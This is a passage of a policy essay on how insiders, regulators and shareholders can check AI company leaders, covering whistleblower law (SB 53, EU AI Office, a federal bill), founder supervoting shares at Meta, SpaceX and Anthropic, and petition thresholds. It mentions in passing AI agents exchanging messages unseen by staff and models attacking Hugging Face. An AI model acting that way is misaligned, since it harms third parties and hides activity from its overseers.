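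American law is no more helpful. It requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but not over who runs the company. It also excludes supervisors, which would rule out some of the senior researchers who know the leaders best. Steinhorn quotes official figures showing that only 3.7% of American workers in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% in other industries. One DeepMind employee nevertheless told her that some people at Anthropic were becoming more open to organising, especially over governance that would centralise power. This second-hand account suggests that at least a few employees see organising as a way to influence who controls the company.

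A union can still give staff the members' contact details, way of holding ballots and money for lawyers that a trigger would need, none of which the chief executive controls. The threat of a strike also gives directors a reason to listen. DeepMind staff have discussed a "research strike", in which they would turn up but do no work to improve Gemini, Google's main AI model.

### A letter that leaders signed too

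On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

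The letter shows that large numbers of AI employees will sign a public statement about danger, and that they can organise across companies that compete fiercely for talent. They might not sign one that opposed their own bosses, though. The Anthropic employees who signed this letter were agreeing with their chief executive. The letter also directed its demands at the government, so it didn't require any company to act.

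AI staff did not try to remove a leader in any of these efforts. The only mass action about a chief executive remains the 2023 OpenAI letter, whose signers wanted him reinstated.

### Whether shares buy loyalty

The main objection to letting employees force a review is that their financial interests may bias them toward the chief executive. AI companies pay many of their employees partly in stock, and many will be grateful to a chief executive who has multiplied its value. The Collective Intelligence Project, which wants staff to have more power, concedes that employees can't always be relied on to act in the public interest, particularly when a small elite stands to make a great deal of money.

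An engineer who owns $4 million of stock would lose $800,000 if dismissing a popular chief executive cut the share price by 20%. Most people would want very strong evidence before accepting that loss to remove their boss, and many would find it easy to believe that the evidence was weak.

A secret ballot weakens this motive more than one might expect. One vote among thousands hardly ever changes the result, so the engineer can vote according to conscience and lose almost nothing. But secrecy doesn't change the votes of employees who are sincerely grateful to the leader or who believe the company would collapse without him. That belief is why Murati wanted Altman back.

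Secrecy also protects people who want to challenge a leader. Google dismissed 28 employees in 2024 after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. Rockstar dismissed 31 union members in 2025; some of them say it was punishing them for union activity, which the company denies. DeepMind's contracts have barred researchers for life from sharing negative opinions about the company. It is looking to change this after a former researcher, Sofia Liguori, made the clause public. An employee under such a contract might be afraid even to pass a petition to a colleague.

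The unions at Google have partly solved the problem of counting supporters without identifying them to their employer. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* promises that Google will not learn who has signed, and the unions use the signatures to show the Central Arbitration Committee how much support they have. A company could similarly have an outside law firm check that a petition's signers were employees and tell the board only how many there were.

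Asking for a review puts less of employees' money at risk than asking for a removal. If news of a review cut the share price by 2%, the same engineer would lose $80,000, but would probably get it back if the chief executive was cleared. An employee who likes the leader can also support a review in the hope that it will end the rumours. At a listed company such as Anthropic, however, a review of the chief executive would almost certainly become public. If investors panicked, staff might turn against the colleagues who had asked for the review.

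A review can also begin without majority support. Most of OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back after the board fired him, but a small minority might have been enough to demand an investigation months earlier. An investigation wouldn't have made the staff any less loyal to Altman, but it would have shown them the evidence before they had to choose between him and the company. The threshold for demanding a review would still need to be high enough that a faction couldn't easily misuse the process.

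Owning shares may sometimes give employees a reason to challenge a leader. An employee whose savings depend on the company has good reason to worry about a chief executive who hides a dangerous flaw in a model, because a disaster or a lawsuit could wipe out those savings. This applies only to misconduct that would hurt the company if it continued. When a leader takes risks that make the company more valuable but harm people outside it, employees who own shares stand to gain from keeping quiet.

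## The view that insiders should alert outside authorities

Some people think insiders should supply the facts and an authority with no stake in the company, such as a regulator, an attorney general or a court, should decide how to respond. This can take fewer people than a staff petition, which may need hundreds of signatures. One engineer with the right document can start an investigation if there is an outside authority to send it to.

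Outside authorities can often demand emails and make executives testify under oath, as OpenAI's executives did in Musk's lawsuit. But very few can remove a chief executive, and employees who approach an outside authority may lose their jobs.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that special corporate structures would not be enough to change this. Until governments supervised the companies properly, they wrote, staff would be among the few people able to hold them to account. They asked companies for four commitments:

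1. Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money or shares that someone has already earned.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let staff raise concerns openly with those bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

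The signers accepted that once a good anonymous channel existed, people should try it before going public. They didn't say who would judge whether a channel had failed, and an employee and a chief executive would probably disagree about that.

The requests would only make it safer to pass on information, without giving anyone new power over who runs a company. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a signer who had left, had risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help to people like him, because they mostly protect reports of illegal acts and many of the dangers he feared were legal.

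### What California protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, meets some of these requests. It gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Someone who tests models for dangerous knowledge of biology should qualify, but an accountant who discovers that the chief executive hid the test results probably would not. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators narrowed the group and weakened other safeguards in late amendments.

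A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

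Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as much higher than the one in federal whistleblower law. The OpenAI staff who noticed agents exchanging messages in May 2026 would have struggled to argue that the messages could lead to a billion dollars of damage. But covered employees can also report breaches of the act itself, which don't have to threaten that much harm. A developer breaches the act if it makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large developer also breaches it by ignoring its own published safety framework. A chief executive who skips a promised test could therefore put the company in breach before anyone is hurt.

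The law protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, one of the employee's managers, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, but not reports to journalists. Employees outside the covered group can use an older California law, but it protects reports of illegal conduct, not reports of danger alone.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and show the reports and the company's responses to officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

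This exception removes the duty to show the chief executive a complaint about himself, but it doesn't forbid anyone from showing it to him or specify who should investigate in his place. If complaints go through a lawyer who reports to him, he might learn of it the same day.

The remedies for retaliation are better. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and the company cannot suspend that relief by appealing. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

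The burden of proof matters because motives are hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

### Europe, New York and Congress

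The European Union's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, has an online reporting tool for people with professional ties to a developer. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can send documents in any EU language and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within 14 whether it can handle the case. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* adds that the office should report back on any action within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

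Until recently, people who used the tool had to rely mainly on this confidentiality for protection. The EU's whistleblower directive, which prohibits retaliation, has covered reports about the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The AI Office began enforcing the act on the same day. An engineer in San Francisco may be able to use the tool but would probably get little protection from the directive, which takes effect through EU members' national laws.

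New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it seems to have no whistleblower section. Staff there would rely on the state's general labour law. Sayidali and colleagues single out that law as an exception, because state laws mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct.

Congress has not passed a national law protecting AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to speed his bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If the bill isn't law when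 this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They would not have to show that the danger was illegal or could kill 50 people. Companies could not force them into private arbitration under a contract signed before the dispute. The bill offers no reward for reporting, whereas the programme for securities fraud does.

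AIWI (2026), a group that supports AI whistleblowers, objects that companies would pay only what they owed the whistleblower, with no separate penalty for retaliating. It proposes fines of up to $10,000 for individuals and 1% of worldwide revenue for organisations. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could then pay $500 million for one violation, but a $10,000 fine would do little to deter a chief executive whose shares are worth $20 billion.

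Congress might also displace some of the state rules. Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's office expected federal law to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. By late November, Trahan favoured letting states keep laws that protect people more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). California's whistleblower section might survive a federal law that left states less room, but staff would have fewer breaches to report if developers no longer owed the state any safety duties.

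### Following one complaint

Imagine a safety engineer in San Francisco who learns that a new model failed a test required by her company's safety framework. The model could help someone make a biological weapon. She also finds a message in which the chief executive told the directors that the model had passed. The company plans to release it in three weeks.

California law protects her because testing is her job and the law lists this kind of danger. But if she uses the anonymous channel, her first monthly update may arrive after the release, and the directors may not see her complaint until the end of the quarter. She would do better to contact a director as well, but the law may not protect a report to a director who is neither her manager nor a covered employee.

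If she writes to California's attorney general, he can investigate and sue the company for skipping the test. Under SB 53 he can recover at most $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of Anthropic's value at its listing price, and the company would pay it, not the chief executive. The message itself may not be a breach, since the ban on misleading statements applies to the developer and the chief executive was misleading the company's own board. The case would be much stronger if the company repeated the claim in the report it must publish with the model.

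The EU's AI Office could take 14 working days to decide whether an insider's complaint falls within its powers. It can eventually fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover and restrict a model's sale in Europe, but it cannot dismiss anyone.

These reports might stop the release or make it expensive, but the chief executive would keep his job unless the directors removed him. Other legal processes can affect him personally.

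| Process | Who can start it | The most it could do to a chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Court removal of a nonprofit's director | In California, a fellow director, the attorney general or enough members | End his seat on the nonprofit's board and bar his return |
| Suit over charitable purpose | An attorney general and, in some states, a director | Undo his decisions or limit his control of charitable assets |
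| Stockholder suit on the company's behalf | A stockholder who owned shares at the time | Make him compensate the company |
| Suit over a public benefit purpose | Holders of 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less | Reverse a decision he and the other directors made |
| Securities fraud suit | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Bar him from running any listed company |

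If the engineer works at OpenAI, the law on nonprofits might help her. California courts can remove a director of a California charity for dishonesty or gross abuse of authority. But the OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit, so a California court might not apply that rule. Delaware's rule is narrower. It generally requires an earlier conviction or a judgment that the director was disloyal, so removing a director would usually take two cases.

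She couldn't bring either kind of case herself. She could take her evidence to a foundation director such as Kolter or Christiano, or to the attorneys general who negotiated OpenAI's undertakings. An attorney general could also argue that releasing the model would betray the charity's purpose. A judge might stop a transaction on that ground, but would probably be reluctant to choose a technology company's management. Even if a court removed the chief executive from the foundation's board, he would still run the company until the company's board dismissed him.

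If Anthropic's chief executive misled the board, an employee who owned stock at the time could sue him on the company's behalf, and any damages would go to the company. She would first have to ask the directors to sue, or show that at least half of them (four on a board of seven) couldn't consider the request impartially. The chief executive and his sister would probably count as two of the four, but she would have to show that at least two other directors couldn't be impartial either. This kind of suit is harder to bring when the board is more independent.

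It would become easier if the directors had read the engineer's complaint and done nothing. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let stockholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose products caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because they had apparently made no effort to monitor food safety. Delaware judges have since held that senior executives have a duty of oversight too. The engineer's complaint would leave a record that the directors knew, so they would be taking a personal risk by ignoring it.

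A suit over the public benefit purpose fits her complaint less well. These directors thought the model was safe because someone had lied to them, so they didn't knowingly put profit ahead of safety. The ownership requirement is also much harder to meet at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI is not yet listed, so its stockholders need the full 2%, which would have cost about $10 billion at the value implied by the foundation's stake in October 2025.

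Reporting to the SEC is the most direct way to put the chief executive's job at risk, but only if the lie also reached investors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff of listed companies who report such fraud. Anthropic's employees may therefore have gained this protection when the company listed, even though it isn't specific to AI. In 2018 the SEC asked a court to bar Musk from running listed companies after he tweeted that he had the money to take Tesla private. He settled and gave up Tesla's chairmanship for at least three years, but remained its chief executive.

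### Evaluators inside the company

Staff might find it easier to talk to an outsider who already works in the building. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could serve as the independent organisation with relevant expertise that the Right to Warn signers wanted.

The engineer could show an embedded evaluator the failed test at lunch. The evaluator would understand it immediately and, with access to the test records, could check it the same day. If the evaluator also briefed the directors, the chief executive would find it hard to tell them the model had passed. This is the only route here that could plausibly work within her three weeks.

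But that conversation may not be legally protected. SB 53 covers disclosures to an outside evaluator only if the evaluator works for a federal authority or has some formal authority within the company. The engineer might have to report the same facts to the attorney general to be sure of protection.

Evaluators could also lack protection. SB 53 covers employees. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn that the federal bill might not protect people contracted to test frontier models. An evaluator employed by a separate testing organisation may be neither the developer's employee nor its independent contractor. AIWI would extend the bill to anyone with access to a system under a written agreement.

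A company could fix much of this by contract. It could promise not to punish staff for speaking to evaluators, and let evaluators take evidence to the directors or a regulator without asking permission. It would also need to make it hard for the chief executive to end the evaluators' access. Without such terms, evaluators might be wary of annoying the person who controls that access. Because their job is to assess models, they might also reasonably think a complaint about a chief executive's honesty was outside their role unless it affected a test.

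### Whether outside authorities are too slow

Outside authorities usually take longer to act than an AI company takes to release its next model. In Europe, the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first step, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These talks may improve a company's safety practices but are unlikely to lead to the removal of its leaders.

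Removing a nonprofit's leader can take years, as it did at the National Rifle Association (NRA), an American gun rights group. In April 2019 its president, Oliver North, raised concerns about spending and pressed its longtime chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, to resign. North lost the dispute and left. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, began investigating at about the same time and sued in August 2020. LaPierre announced his resignation in January 2024, days before the trial. A jury found that he owed the NRA more than $4 million. In July 2024 a judge barred him from paid positions there for ten years.

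An AI company could train several generations of models in five years. Still, James's case drove out a leader whom the board had supported and North had failed to remove. LaPierre left before any court ordered him to, so counting only court-ordered removals would understate the effect of these cases. One example doesn't show how often this happens, and personal spending is much easier to prove than reckless management of an AI system.

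Supporters can reply that an authority can help before it finishes a case. Directors who doubt a chief executive's account may act once a regulator starts asking for the documents behind it. This helps only where the directors are willing and able to dismiss him. At Meta, where Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, directors might decide it was safer to wait for the court.

### Political pressure

The authorities who receive complaints are often politicians or their appointees. James had called the NRA a terrorist organisation while running for office, so her critics saw the case as political. An ambitious attorney general could likewise use a weak complaint to attack an unpopular AI company. A government that buys a company's models might also overlook a strong complaint against that company. SB 53 gives officials some scope to do this, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful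 activity by the federal government.

Courts only partly limit how officials use their powers. When New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the NRA, she had to persuade a jury with evidence, and the judge refused her request to dissolve the organisation. But an investigation can damage a company long before any case reaches court, and a regulator who decides to do nothing may never have to explain why. California's secrecy rules make inaction harder to notice by exempting employees' reports from public records requests, though this also protects whistleblowers and trade secrets. From January 2027, California's attorney general need only publish anonymised, combined information about the reports each year.

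Politicians can also help a leader survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Jensen Huang resigning that month as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. In its account, the board was preparing to remove him and announced on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back. It says he was chief executive again by 23 November, after President Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed the directors.

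Politics entered the decision without anyone having to file a complaint with a regulator, so keeping complaints inside a company wouldn't have prevented that. A formal legal process would at least have left a public record of who asked for what.

A safer arrangement would let insiders choose between several authorities that answer to different voters. An employee who distrusted the federal government could go to California or the European Union instead. The White House has opposed at least one state's attempt to provide another option. In February 2026 it said it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue, Broadband Breakfast reports. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

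## The view that leaders should be hard to remove

The power to remove a bad leader can also be used against a good one. Some founders and investors think that, at an AI company, removing a good leader is a greater danger than keeping a bad one. They want the person in charge to have enough votes to survive a hostile board or disappointed shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg has that protection at Meta, and Elon Musk has even more of it at SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

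### The case for founder control

Suppose a company finds that its newest model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The chief executive wants to hold it back for six months, which would cost billions in sales, and a competitor offers to buy the company and release the model at once. If every share carries one vote, the stockholders can elect directors who will accept, but a founder with most of the votes can refuse.

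Companies usually defend unequal voting as a way to let founders pursue a longer-term vision, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic ties the argument to its mission. In a filing described by The Straits Times, it calls its seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also points out that it has passed up revenue before, for example by saving computing power for research and safety instead of building image and video generators.

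The founders' ordinary shares would not protect such choices. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, and the other six founders own roughly as much each, for a total of around 14%. However, Anthropic made these choices before the founders had Class F, their special voting share, so the examples show what the founders may want to protect but not that protecting it requires a guaranteed majority.

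Governments can put pressure on directors too. In August 2025 President Trump publicly called for Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, to resign. Tan kept his job, but similar pressure could push out a chief executive who refused a military contract. A chief executive who controlled the votes would not have to worry about the directors giving in, though the government could still threaten the company's other business.

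A sudden removal can itself be dangerous. OpenAI had two interim chief executives in five days in 2023. If that had happened in July 2026, while its models were attacking Hugging Face, staff might not have known whose orders to follow. This is a good reason to have a successor ready and avoid surprise votes, but a weaker reason to make removal nearly impossible, because keeping a reckless leader through an emergency could be worse than changing leaders during one.

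Supporters can also argue that dividing power makes it unclear who is responsible. If a safety committee, two boards and a management team all have some say over a release, each may assume that another has checked it. With one person in control, everybody knows who made the decision. But that knowledge is of limited use if nobody can act on it, since a controlling founder can accept full responsibility for a disaster and keep the job.

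All these arguments are strongest when the leader is more careful than the people who would choose a replacement, but shares with extra votes protect a careless founder just as much as a careful one.

### Zuckerberg's votes at Meta

Meta's Class B shares carry ten votes each and its Class A shares carry one. NorthStar Asset Management (2026), an investment firm that wants all shares to have equal votes, calculates that Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes but only 14% of the economic interest. Meta's directors can dismiss him as chief executive, but he can then replace them.

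NorthStar asked Meta stockholders in May 2026 to support a plan for one vote per share. *Meta AGM Results*, a post on a corporate governance blog, reports that the proposal received 26.5% of the vote, or 85.2% excluding Zuckerberg's 3.4 billion votes, which the post assumes he cast entirely against it. An earlier proposal, which recommended phasing out unequal voting within seven years, got 25.79%, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

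Zuckerberg's votes can also keep a director on the board. John Elkann, who had attended fewer of Meta's meetings than most other directors, won re-election with 82.7% of the vote, but would have had 44.6% without Zuckerberg's votes.

Equal voting might still do little for safety. By the blog's figures, only 32.9% of the other votes supported a proposal on oversight of how Meta uses data for AI, and 21.3% supported one on data protection and AI chatbots. A proposal on child safety and executive pay got 11.1%. The Straits Times reported that Meta agreed that August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Some investors may have disliked the wording of these proposals rather than their aims, but the votes give little reason to think that investors would have made Meta much more cautious if Zuckerberg had not been able to outvote them.

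### Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX also has some shares with ten votes each and others with one. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before its shares were priced, Musk would have about 82% of the votes after the listing. He owns most of the Class B shares, whose holders vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of nine.

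The charter described in that filing also requires a majority of the Class B votes to remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so the directors cannot dismiss him unless he agrees. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor quoted in Deccan Chronicle, calls the clause "not common".

Musk and Zuckerberg would probably both prevail against their boards, but the difference between SpaceX and Meta could still matter. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg and publish their reasons, and he would then have to replace them while his staff and regulators watched. SpaceX's directors could resign and publish their reasons, but Musk would remain in charge throughout.

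Musk could also sell most of his stock without losing this protection. When an owner sells a Class B share, it generally becomes a Class A share, which has one vote. The filing's figures imply that Musk would have about 5.2 billion Class B shares after the listing and everyone else about 477 million. If the others kept theirs, he could eventually sell 90% of his and still own more than half of the remaining Class B shares. He would then have well under half of the total vote, but he would still elect most of the directors, and nobody could remove him without his consent. Class B shares that pass to family members can keep their ten votes, so his heirs could inherit control of the board.

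Other stockholders can do very little. To put most kinds of proposal to a vote, they must own 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, and have held them for six months. They must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Together they hold about 18%, so they can't do this without asking Musk for his support. They can nominate directors without meeting these conditions, but he can outvote them.

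SpaceX is a Texas company, and Texas law lets a listed company set the same 3% threshold for suing its leaders on the company's behalf. At a Delaware company, an engineer with a few shares could try to bring such a case. Among SpaceX's other directors and executives, only Antonio Gracias controls enough stock to meet that threshold, through his investment funds. A federal court has upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company, though SpaceX acknowledges that more challenges are possible.

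Someone who met the threshold would have to show fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers, so carelessness with a dangerous model would not be enough. SpaceX's bylaws also send most disputes to the Texas Business Court or to arbitration, and they bar stockholders from suing as a group. In TechCrunch's *Forget ‘TechnoKing’* (2026), Lipton, a legal expert, concludes that in most cases "There isn't going to be a lawsuit." She says founders of Delaware companies could also have extra votes, but had to accept closer court supervision in return.

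In early 2024, Musk wrote that he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla before making it a leader in AI, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). He said that would be enough to be influential, "but not so much that I can't be overturned". At SpaceX, he has more than three times that share of the votes, and other investors cannot overturn him.

### What share prices show

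Supporters of founder control can point to good returns. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Over their first three years, the stocks of companies with unequal voting beat similar stocks by about 19 percentage points on average, while those of companies with one class of shares trailed by 2.4 points.

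The gap is large, but unequal voting may not have caused it. Founders of unusually promising companies can demand extra votes because investors are eager to buy in, and those companies might have done just as well with equal voting. A few very large successes can also raise an average. Three years is too short to show how a company performs after its founder has been in charge for fifteen.

Studies that follow companies for longer find that the advantage fades. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared American companies that had unequal voting with similar companies that had one class of shares. Investors valued the companies with unequal voting more highly at listing, but the difference disappeared within roughly six to nine years. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found a similar decline in *Sticking Around Too Long?*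 (2019), and also found that older companies with unequal voting were less innovative and less productive than their counterparts. One possible explanation is that investors value a founder's vision while the company is young, but unequal voting makes it harder for them to replace the founder when that vision becomes outdated. The comparisons cannot prove this, because the companies chose their own voting rules.

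None of this research measures safety. A stock can rise because a company released a model early and was lucky, or because its chief executive lied about a failed test and nobody found out. If a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, most three-year periods will contain no catastrophe, and returns over those periods can look excellent. A company that turns down profitable products out of caution may be worth less as a result. Share prices would reflect the danger better if companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, but a company can go bankrupt long before it has paid for a disaster that kills thousands of people.

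The returns are therefore reasonable evidence about whether founder control is good for investors in a young company, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it makes an AI company's leaders more careful or more honest.

### When the leader is the problem

The main objection to founder control is that it does the most harm when removal matters most. The power to remove a leader makes little difference while he is honest and competent, but a founder who starts hiding test results can use his votes to block removal by the people who have found out.

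Before SpaceX listed, the heads of three large public pension funds made a version of this objection in *Letter to SpaceX re* (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost). They complained that public stockholders would bear most of the financial risk without a proportional say in electing directors or removing management.

The Council of Institutional Investors raised a similar objection in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). Its members accept that founder-led companies can create a lot of value, but they believe that unequal voting entrenches managers and damages stockholders' returns over time. The letter cites no study for the claim about returns, though the research on older companies lends it some support.

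Founders can answer that they have more to lose than anyone else. If SpaceX collapsed, Musk would lose more than any pension fund, so he has a strong reason not to ruin the company. This is a fair point about mistakes that destroy the company, but it doesn't cover risks that are profitable for the company and dangerous for everyone else. A founder may also sincerely misjudge a risk, especially if the people around him depend on him for their jobs.

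The pension funds' remedy has a similar gap, because it would give power to investors, who also profit when a dangerous product sells well. Someone worried mainly about safety could agree with every criticism of Musk's control and still not want investors to have it.

### Expiry dates, shared control and removal for cause

The most common compromise is to let a founder's extra votes expire. The Council of Institutional Investors wants them to expire within seven years of listing, unless each class of shares votes to extend them. SpaceX has no expiry date for its extra votes. Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, presented some evidence for expiry dates in a 2018 speech. Among companies that had listed with unequal voting, those whose founders could keep control forever were worth considerably less after seven or more years than those with an expiry clause.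 Founders who accept a time limit may run better companies anyway, so the clause may not explain the whole difference.

Seven years is a long time in AI. If SpaceX had accepted the council's proposal in June 2026, Musk could have kept his extra votes until June 2033, by which time xAI might have trained a dozen generations of models. A shorter period would give investors a say sooner but give founders less of the protection they want. A leader who knows when the extra votes expire may also rush a risky project to finish it before then.

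The extra votes can lapse after an event instead of on a date, such as when the founder stops working at the company, dies or sells most of his stock. Anthropic's Class F works partly like this, since it begins to lapse when too few founders remain. Such a rule keeps absent founders and their heirs from running the company, but it doesn't limit the power of an active founder who makes terrible decisions.

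Both kinds of expiry leave open who should get the power next. With ordinary shares, the power goes to the other stockholders, which defeats the purpose if the founder's votes were meant to protect a mission from investors. A charter could instead pass the votes to a body like Anthropic's trust. Founders who say they want control only for the mission's sake should find this easier to accept than those who simply want to stay in charge.

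Anthropic's seven founders share control of Class F. This is better than one person holding the votes, because a founder who became erratic would have to persuade colleagues who know him well. But The Straits Times reports that the seven have stayed united since leaving OpenAI and that some have known each other for more than a decade, so they may share blind spots. Shared control is likely to protect better against one founder's bad judgment than against a mistake that all seven find reasonable.

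Allowing removal only for stated causes would protect a leader who makes an unpopular decision but not one who commits fraud. Anthropic's founders have accepted such a rule for their own company, Founder LLC, whose members can be removed for "cause". For a chief executive, the rule's effect would depend heavily on how it defined cause. If it covered only crimes and proven fraud, OpenAI's directors probably could not have dismissed Altman in 2023, since their complaint was that he had not been consistently candid with them. A definition that included any loss of trust would hardly restrict a board.

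An AI company could write a narrower list that fits its own dangers. The list might include knowingly giving directors a false account of a safety test, or releasing a model that an authorized committee had blocked. People the leader had not appointed, perhaps a panel of retired judges, would have to decide whether he had done something on the list. Their decision could take months, so the rule would need to let the board suspend him in the meantime. Many founders would object to the suspension more than to the list, because a board could use a weak accusation to suspend a leader during the few weeks when a decision mattered most.

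## Whether a faction can misuse the power

Founders fear that a hostile board will use a weak accusation against them when it would do the most harm. Executives who want the chief executive's job, or researchers angry that the company has delayed their model, could use a petition or a staff vote in the same way. A leader's friends can also act as a faction by using the rules to stop a review that ought to happen.

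### False alarms and misses

Insiders might use a trigger against a leader who has done nothing seriously wrong (a false alarm), or the trigger might fail against one who has (a miss). Making a trigger harder to use reduces false alarms but causes more misses.

Suppose two AI companies have 1,000 employees each. At one, the chief executive has delayed a popular model for good safety reasons, and 250 employees would sign a petition for a review of her leadership. At the other, the chief executive has lied to the directors about a failed test, and 300 would sign. If a petition needs 200 signatures, both leaders face a review. If it needs 280, only the one who lied does, and if it needs 350, neither does. Whoever writes the rule can't know these numbers in advance, so requiring more signatures to protect honest leaders will sometimes protect dishonest ones too.

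A petition to remove a leader who delays a launch out of caution could easily attract more signatures than one to remove a leader who fakes a test result. Everyone at the company notices the delay, but perhaps only 20 people know about the faked result.

Factions can also act without any formal rule. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe the company's politics. A pressure campaign of this kind has no threshold, no secret ballot and no right of reply for its target, so even an imperfect formal trigger can be fairer.

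### A low bar for review and a high bar for removal

A false alarm does much less harm if it leads only to a review. If the investigator clears the chief executive, the company has paid some legal fees and been distracted for a few weeks, but with a wrongful removal it may lose a good leader. It therefore makes sense to let a fairly small group start a review and to require much more support for a removal.

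Voters in Taiwan can recall a legislator, or remove one before the term ends, in three steps. Campaigners must collect signatures from 1% of the voters in the constituency and then from 10%, after which a vote is held. The legislator loses the seat only if more people vote for recall than against it and the votes for recall come to at least 25% of all eligible voters.

In 2025, campaigners in Taiwan forced recall votes on 31 legislators from the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party (*Taiwan's Great Recall Movement Is Officially Over*, The Diplomat, 2025). The governing party had lost its majority the year before. It would have regained control at once if 12 KMT members had lost their seats (Hsu and Chen, *All 24 KMT lawmakers, Hsinchu mayor survive recall votes*, 2025). DW reported that the KMT called the campaign a power grab. The campaigners said the legislators were too close to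 China and were obstructing the government.

All 31 survived. On 26 July, when Taiwan held 25 of the votes (one of them on a mayor), support passed the 25% mark in seven, but in each of these more people voted against recall than for it. A ballot open to everyone saved those seven politicians. A determined party can find enough people who want someone gone to fill a petition almost anywhere, but a ballot also counts the people who want that person to stay.

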